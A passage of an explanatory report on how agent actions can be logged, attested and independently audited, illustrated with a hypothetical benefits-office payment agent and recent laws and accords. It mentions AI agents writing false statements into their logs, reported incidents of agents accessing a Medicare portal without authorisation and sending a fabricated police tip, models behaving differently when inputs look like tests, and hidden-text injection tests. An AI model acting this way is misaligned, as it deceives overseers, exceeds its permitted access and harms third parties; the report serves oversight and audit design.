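Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight records (2³) and 20 for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰), which the benefits agent would take almost three years to produce if it made 1,000 payment records a night. At 32 bytes per hash, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, plus the record itself.

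The auditor can also ask for a consistency proof, another set of hashes that shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added at the end. Public logs of website security certificates already use both kinds of proof.

### Integrity is only one of four properties

An auditor can ask four separate questions about a log. Has anyone changed it (integrity)? Does it include every action (completeness)? Are its statements correct (truth)? Did the agent or person named in each record take the recorded action (attribution)?

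Hash chains and Merkle trees let an organisation check the integrity of its logs. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report that it had found no evidence of tampering. With an ordinary log file, the office could only report that it had found no evidence. If it lodges hashes with the audit office, it can prove that the log is unchanged since each deposit.

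The other three properties need different evidence, because an operator can build a flawless chain from records that are incomplete or false.

#### Completeness

If the agent makes a payment and the harness never records it, the chain has no gap, because the next record follows the last one the harness wrote. Numbering the records doesn't help, since the unrecorded payment never received a number.

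A policy gateway that every payment has to pass through makes omissions much harder, because the gateway writes the record itself, on a machine that the agent can't change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a system. It checks each tool call on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials, and allows access to passwords and keys only after approving the call.

The order of the steps matters. If the gateway sends the payment first and crashes before writing the record, the payment is missing from the log. The gateway should therefore work as follows:

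1. Write the request and the decision to the log.
2. Send the order to the bank.
3. Add the bank's reply.

A crash after the first step leaves an entry without a result, and a clerk can ask the bank what happened. If the log's storage is full or unreachable, the gateway should stop sending payments. Otherwise, an attacker could keep payments from being logged by filling the disk.

The bank's statement is an independent check. If it lists 812 payments for the night and the gateway's log contains 811, one payment bypassed the gateway. *Notarized Agents* (2026) turns this idea into a protocol in which the party that receives an agent's request vouches for a receipt. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar similarly advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and relying on the log of the system it acted on.

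Neither the gateway nor the bank can detect everything the agent fails to do. If the agent skips a claim, it sends no payment order, so there is nothing to record. To find skipped claims, the office would have to make what may be the most important comparison for a claimant waiting for rent money, checking the claims that arrived against those that received a decision.

#### Truth

The agent could write "payslip confirmed with employer" without having contacted the employer. The harness would sign the record, the gateway would add it to the chain and the audit office would receive the hash. Every cryptographic check would pass, although the statement is false. A later correction would look suspicious, because the chain protects the original.

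When an AI agent supplies the evidence about its own conduct, "the witness is also the suspect", as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* puts it. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a test protocol that avoids this problem. Before the test, the evaluators decide what evidence will settle each question, and this evidence can't come solely from the system under test. They might use a table of who may do what, or measure the agent's effects on the systems it uses. Otherwise, showing that a report really came from the agent would be treated as proof that the report is true. The protocol hasn't produced results yet.

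The benefits office can apply the same principle to its payment record. The gateway sent the order for 480 euros, so its entry about the amount is fairly strong evidence, and the bank's reference supports it. The statement "income below the limit" comes from the model and has no such support. The harness could store the employer's signed reply or the response from the tax office's server to make the claim about the employer checkable.

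Even an honest record can contain a false fact, such as the income on a forged payslip.

#### Attribution

A valid signature shows which key signed a record. It identifies the agent only if no other program had access to that key, and it identifies the responsible person only if the record includes a delegation.

*aiAuthZ* addresses a harder case, in which a legitimate agent follows instructions from the wrong person. It attaches a signature, a single-use number and a time limit to every message from a user. Only the latest verified human message can then authorize a tool call, so hidden text in a document can't authorize one.

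The system uses a kind of signature called an HMAC, in which the sender and the checker share a secret key. This works well for deciding whether to allow an action, but it's weaker evidence in a dispute because the checker could have produced the same signature. If a clerk denies ordering a payment, the office needs a signature from a private key that only the clerk had.

### Tying a record to the machine that wrote it

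*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* also proposes a way to combine records with remote attestation. It centres on the action evidence package, a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The software hashes the outcome together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The machine's security chip, a TPM, then signs this hash along with its measurements of the machine. Anyone who later substituted a different outcome would need a new signature from the chip.

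The reviewer gets two verdicts for each action. The record shows whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The attestation shows whether the machine was attested (as expected), contested (different from what the operator claimed) or expired (the evidence is out of date). An authorised action on a contested machine is the most revealing combination, because the log shows no problem but the attestation shows different software from what the operator claimed.

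The author, Anton Sokolov, tested the design with a program that imitates a TPM and a simple verifier of his own:

| Test | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected software and a fresh random number | Attested |
| A different measurement for the AI model | Contested |
| An old signed report, presented again | Expired |
| A false outcome attached to a valid report | Rejected |

All four tests gave the intended result. They show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence of security in actual use because the record was artificial, the "model" was only a hash, and every action counted as authorised from the start.

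In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) replaced his simple verifier with Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows the same internet standards as the RATS architecture (RFC 9334). This time he put the hash of the outcome into one of the TPM's measurement registers. Veraison accepted the genuine report and rejected both a swapped outcome and a report with one altered byte.

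However, Veraison also accepted an old report that Sokolov resubmitted. It had issued a fresh random number for the new session and included that number in its result, but the code that checks TPM reports never compared it with the number in the report. The random number therefore gave no protection against reused reports. Sokolov read the code for five types of hardware evidence and found the same omission in both TPM-based types. The code for the other three, including the one for AMD's confidential virtual machines, compared the numbers.

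He fixed the problem with one extra line of code and a short rule that compares the two numbers. Veraison then accepted the report in its original session and rejected the same bytes in a later one. He told the project about the problem in June 2026, and a contributor proposed a partial fix in July. Before relying on a verifier, an auditor can test it with an old report, because the result may display the right number even if nothing checked it.

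The second experiment still used a simulated TPM. It also required giving Veraison the hash of the correct outcome beforehand, which the benefits office couldn't do for payments its agent hadn't made yet. The earlier method suits payments better because it signs the outcome together with the random number and needs no list of expected outcomes.

Both methods protect the outcome from the moment the software hashes it. If the software records a false statement, the chip signs the hash of that false statement. Sokolov accepts that an action evidence package can't by itself prove truth, legal compliance or the honesty of the software that produced it. His design contributes most to integrity and attribution.

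### The Medicare portal and the 84-day delay

Records shorten an investigation only if someone reads them and tells the people affected. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later.

That figure is the time OpenAI took to discover the access plus the time it then took to inform Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while a contract or a law could shorten the second. Many legal deadlines, including the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning, don't start until an organisation knows about an incident, so a company that notices nothing for 80 days can still meet them.

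In another case from the same article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and this went undetected for 72 days, until late September. Anthropic could have had a complete, tamper-evident log of the message throughout that time and still not discovered it.

The affected organisation therefore needs its own log and must keep it long enough. Amazon's cloud service shows customers the past 90 days of account activity by default. An organisation relying on this that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save the evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, by which time the records of it would have dropped out of the default history. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in all of these cases. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum, but it applies to those who provide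 or use a high-risk AI system, so it wouldn't require the victim of somebody else's agent to keep anything.

A victim's own log may show only a visit from an unfamiliar address. The victim needs the operator's records to learn that an agent was responsible and what it was trying to do. The October practices advise operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. The National Law Review recommends that companies check the confidentiality terms in their contracts with model developers in advance, since these could hinder this sharing.

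### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The more completely the benefits office records its agent's work, the more it stores about people's income, health and families. Reasoning traces are a particular problem because the agent may repeat a diagnosis or speculate about a claimant's relationship. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop also saw that preserving prompts, outputs and tool calls conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them.

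EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum still applies, because a legal duty to keep logs is itself a valid reason to keep them. But Article 19 makes an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duty covers only the automatic logs, so it doesn't justify the office keeping a copy of every payslip for years in case it proves useful.

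The office can reduce the conflict by storing the documents separately from the chained record. The record would contain the amount, the decision, the delegation and a hash of each document. Each payslip and reasoning trace would have its own deletion date. When the office deletes a payslip, the chain remains valid because it was built from the payslip's hash.

A plain hash may still reveal what it stands for. If someone knows that a hash covers only a payment between 1 cent and 500 euros, there are 50,000 possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all in well under a second. The office should add a long random number to each item before hashing it and store that number with the item. Once the office has deleted both the item and the number, nobody can in practice guess the item from the hash. Until then, the hash may still count as personal data, because the office can link it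 to a claimant.

Deletion can also hurt the claimant. If the office deletes her payslip after six months and she appeals after eight, the hash shows that the agent read some document, but nobody can see what income it listed. The office should base its retention period on the time allowed for appeals, even if that is longer than the AI Act's minimum, and suspend deletion for any claim in dispute. The National Law Review advises settling such questions before an incident, while lawyers and engineers still have time to agree.

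An agency can keep a record while restricting who may read it. CISA's guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, separates logs that analysts need to search immediately from older logs in cheaper storage and from evidence that nobody may alter. The benefits office could let its security staff search amounts and times while keeping reasoning traces encrypted until investigators need them. A Merkle proof also lets the office give the claimant's lawyer the claimant's record and 20 hashes without revealing anyone else's claim.

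## Auditing: how an operator could show that it complies

Even if the benefits office keeps a complete, tamper-evident log, someone has to examine it before people outside the office can know whether the office follows its own rules. Claimants have more reason to trust the conclusion if that person is independent. In an audit, an independent party collects evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports how well the two match. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that auditors of leading AI developers must have deep, secure access to information that isn't public.

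Suppose the office claims that a clerk approves every payment above 500 euros. It could support this claim in several ways:

- With monitoring, software watches payments as they happen and alerts staff if one lacks a clerk's approval.
- In a self-assessment, the head of payments reviews last month's payments and signs a statement that the office complied.
- For certification, an accredited body checks the office's procedures against a published standard and issues a certificate, often valid for several years.
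- In an audit, the audit office chooses which payments to examine, gets the statement directly from the bank and looks for a clerk's signature on each payment above the limit.

Certifiers often audit an operator before issuing a certificate. But the certificate shows only that the operator met the standard, while a good audit report also describes the exceptions and any evidence the auditor couldn't get.

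An auditor who relies on the operator's own documents can miss a lot. The accountancy firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after 1.9 billion euros listed in those accounts turned out not to exist.

### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

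The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the text, gives more detail. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published.

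The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and explain the method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The engrossed bill lists both failing to have an audit and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework as violations. A critical audit report could therefore give the attorney general evidence for a case.

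The benefits office doesn't train models, so it has no duty under this act. The developer of its model might, but the audit would mainly cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An agent that wrongly paid 1,000 claims of 500 euros overnight would cause a loss of 500,000 euros, far below that threshold.

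### California: rules for the auditors

California's *AB 1405* (enacted text, CalMatters, 2026) prohibits anyone who is not on a state register from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered AI audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor can't audit a system that it materially helped to design or operate. It can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and its staff can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. The auditor must disclose in its report any gaps in the evidence or access it received, and must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards.

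The law doesn't require any company to have an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't require independent audits either. CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on how third-party organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

The state has to say on the register that registration isn't a mark of quality, but it can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

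### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI) agreed on outside checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and only one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of oversight:

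1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
4. an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The internal controls should also keep models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to technical systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

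The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor could start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. If the companies write lenient standards, even a careful auditor can only confirm that they met those standards.

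OpenAI has linked its recent agreements with four evaluators to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. The evaluators have these tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
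- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

This is much more access than outsiders usually get, but the evaluators are studying particular questions, and none has to determine whether OpenAI complies with the accord as a whole. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire later audited the models it had helped debug, it would be reviewing its own work, which California's rules prohibit in a covered audit.

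### European standards and the presumption of conformity

For most high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, including decisions on benefits, the provider checks its own system, prepares technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system conforms. The Act doesn't require an outside audit of the benefits agent, so an office that builds its own agent assesses itself. National authorities can demand the documentation afterwards and, under certain conditions, the source code.

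The provider has to show that its security is "appropriate", which is difficult without a more specific test. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply one. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

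Suppose a harmonised standard on cybersecurity requires certain tests with hidden instructions, and the benefits agent passes them. An authority that doubts the agent's security would have to show what is wrong with it, for example by demonstrating that the agent follows a kind of hidden text the tests didn't include. The presumption wouldn't extend to accuracy or human oversight unless the standard covered them.

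The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act standards. That October they opened the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, to public comment and announced measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal, so an auditor should check there before accepting a supplier's claim to "conform to the AI Act standards".

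A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, doesn't create the presumption either. It may still be useful evidence that an operator has assigned responsibilities and reviews its risks.

### Assurance levels and access

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit:

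| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
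| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, auditors might examine a model's internal workings and training, review the company's governance records and use of computing power, and interview staff. They need to look beyond the model because a company can cause harm with a system it never releases. Some information may be too sensitive to copy, so part of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests having AI systems summarise material that the company can't share directly.

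The levels are for frontier developers, but the same idea works for the benefits office. In a basic audit, the office would export its log and answer the auditor's questions. A more demanding auditor would get payment data from the bank and attestation results from the verifier, visit without notice and interview clerks. To rule out deception entirely, the auditor would also have to confirm that the office had no second server or unrecorded access to the bank, and that no employee had secretly told the agent's vendor about the tests.

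Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the benefits agent, the verifier could mark the test results as expired the first night the measurements show a different version.

### Objections: independence, cost and secrecy

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports serious problems may lose the next contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

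Illinois bans paying auditors by result, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to prevent such switching. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, like the one the United States set up for company auditors after the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could conduct such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

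The benefits office is in a better position to show that it complies, because a national audit office can audit it. The state funds the audit office, so it doesn't depend on the benefits office for its next contract.

Audits are expensive because few people can examine both an AI system and the organisation that runs it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could grow too fast and become a box-ticking exercise. A large developer can afford a full audit, but a small public body may spend more on auditing an agent than the agent saves. The office can lower the cost by having software check every record against fixed rules, such as payment limits, so that auditors only spend time on questions that need judgement.

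The Illinois bill allows developers to redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published reports, though they must describe the redactions and give reasons where possible. Developers may also forbid auditors to take notes or keep copies. These precautions can protect a model from theft, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's conclusion later. A firm that audited the same developer under California law would have to keep its supporting documents for ten years, which could conflict with a ban on copying.

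### Attestable Audits

A developer may not want an auditor to have the model's weights, and the auditor may not want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the test in a TEE, so that neither party has to reveal its material to the other.

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys and signs a report that covers both the image and the public key.
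2. The developer and the auditor each check this report. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system.
4. Only one overall result leaves the TEE. The hardware signs it together with the hashes of the model, code and questions.
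5. A public log stores the signed result.

A user can later send a prompt to the model in another TEE. That TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and returns a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response.

An auditor could test the benefits agent on forged payslips this way while keeping the payslips secret from both the office and the vendor. Neither could change the signed result afterwards, and the auditor could reuse the payslips next year.

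#### What the researchers ran and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves use ordinary processors and have limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and harmful requests. The table compares the compressed model in the enclave with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

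| | Enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the price of running the model on ordinary processors without an enclave. At the measured speeds, a test of one million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU.

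Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, though they haven't built one. Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown on an H100, which suggests that this estimate may be too high, at least for running the model. Schnabl and colleagues also listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation, but Asad and Grunseid have since used eight B200s together in confidential mode.

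#### Questions the method leaves open

The signed result shows which test ran, but not whether it was a good one. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test in advance, and everyone else sees only its hash. A claimant who wants to know whether the test's payslips resembled real forgeries has to trust the auditor and the regulator.

Compression creates another gap. The TEE can prove that the small model came from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the small model as a valid approximation. Some caution seems warranted, since accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points in their results, partly due to compression and partly due to a shorter context (the amount of text the model can take in at once). If the office uses the full model, the auditor should test that model.

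A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. The TEE hides the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them. Auditors can reduce this risk by making the test claims look like ordinary ones.

The three tests also measured single responses. For an audit of the benefits agent, the TEE would have to contain the agent's harness, system prompt and tools, along with a simulated bank. A test of the model alone wouldn't show whether the harness lets the agent split a payment.

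The parties still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which result to believe. But each repetition puts the model and the questions on another machine, and a flaw in any of these machines could expose both.

### How many actions an auditor has to check

Tests show how the agent handles prepared cases. To find out what it did with real claims, the auditor needs a sample from the log. If a share *p* of all actions breaks a rule and the auditor checks *n* actions chosen independently at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

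P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction *p* of actions break the rule and an auditor checks *n* actions at random, the chance that all *n* are compliant is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one action in 1,000 breaks the rule and the auditor checks 3,000, the chance of finding a violation is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

| Actions that break the rule | Actions checked | Chance of finding at least one |
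|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 26% |

These figures hold only if the log is complete, which a hash chain can't show, and the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor recognises only half of the breaches, the chance of finding one in 3,000 actions falls from 95% to 78%. The auditor would have to check about 5,990 actions to bring the chance back to 95%. A payment over the limit is much easier to recognise than a good forgery, so the same sample gives much less assurance about false claims than about payment limits.

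The way the auditor draws the sample is just as important. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 claims a night, or 365,000 a year, and all 365 breaches happened on one night after a faulty update. An auditor who reads three whole nights also checks 3,000 decisions but has less than a 1% chance of picking the night with the breaches. Drawing 3,000 decisions at random from the whole year again gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. The audit office should also choose the record numbers itself, after the benefits office has lodged the hash that covers them. Otherwise, the benefits office could correct the chosen records before lodging the hash.

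An audit that checks a sample of decisions can miss every breach. If 182 of the year's decisions broke the rule, a sample of 3,000 would miss all of them more than a fifth of the time.

At ten minutes per file, checking 3,000 decisions takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Since a program can check all 365,000 records against the payment limit, that time is better spent checking whether the agent judged claims correctly. Refusals need a separate sample because the log may contain far fewer refusals than payments, and a wrong refusal may do more harm than a wrong payment.

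### Evidence for each duty

The table applies the main security duties to the benefits agent. Hardware alone isn't enough for any of them.

| Duty | Evidence | Where it comes from | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A certificate for a key that only the agent uses, and an entry in the office's register of agents | Hardware and records | Whether someone misled the agent into using its key |
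| Least privilege | A list of permissions, and failed attempts to open personnel files or change account numbers | Records, testing and human judgement | Whether the agent misuses access that it needs |
| Approval | A clerk's signature on every payment above 500 euros, and clerks' decisions on planted faulty claims | Records and testing | How carefully clerks read ordinary claims |
| Containment | The network filter's settings, and failed attempts to reach blocked addresses | Hardware and testing | Whether the office knows about every connection |
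| Approved version | Signed measurements from each night that match a build the auditor made from reviewed code | Hardware and human judgement | Flaws that reviewers missed, and changes after start-up |
| Logging | Hashes lodged with the audit office, the bank's statement and the list of claims received | Records | Whether statements that only the model supplied are true |
| Shutdown | The time from the order to stop until the bank rejects the agent's credential, measured in a drill | Testing | Whether staff would notice a real problem in time |
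| Resistance to manipulation | The share of secret test claims with hidden text or forged documents that the agent pays | Testing | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

Every approval signature can be valid even if nobody reviewed the claims. If one clerk approved 40 claims in four minutes, the auditor has good reason to doubt that the clerk read them. Planting a few faulty claims in the clerk's queue gives better evidence, provided that the office can stop payment on any the clerk approves.

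A shutdown drill should cover the whole route to the bank as well as the command that ends the program. The auditor could give the shutdown order without warning at 2 a.m. and check how many claims the night staff could process by hand.

The table omits some risks because the office doesn't control them. For example, claimants may start using their own agents to fill in forms, and those agents may learn from one another which wording gets a claim approved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls cover. An audit of the benefits office might find every control working while approvals of false claims rose across several agencies. To detect this, the agencies would have to compare their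 results, or a body with access to all the results would have to do so.
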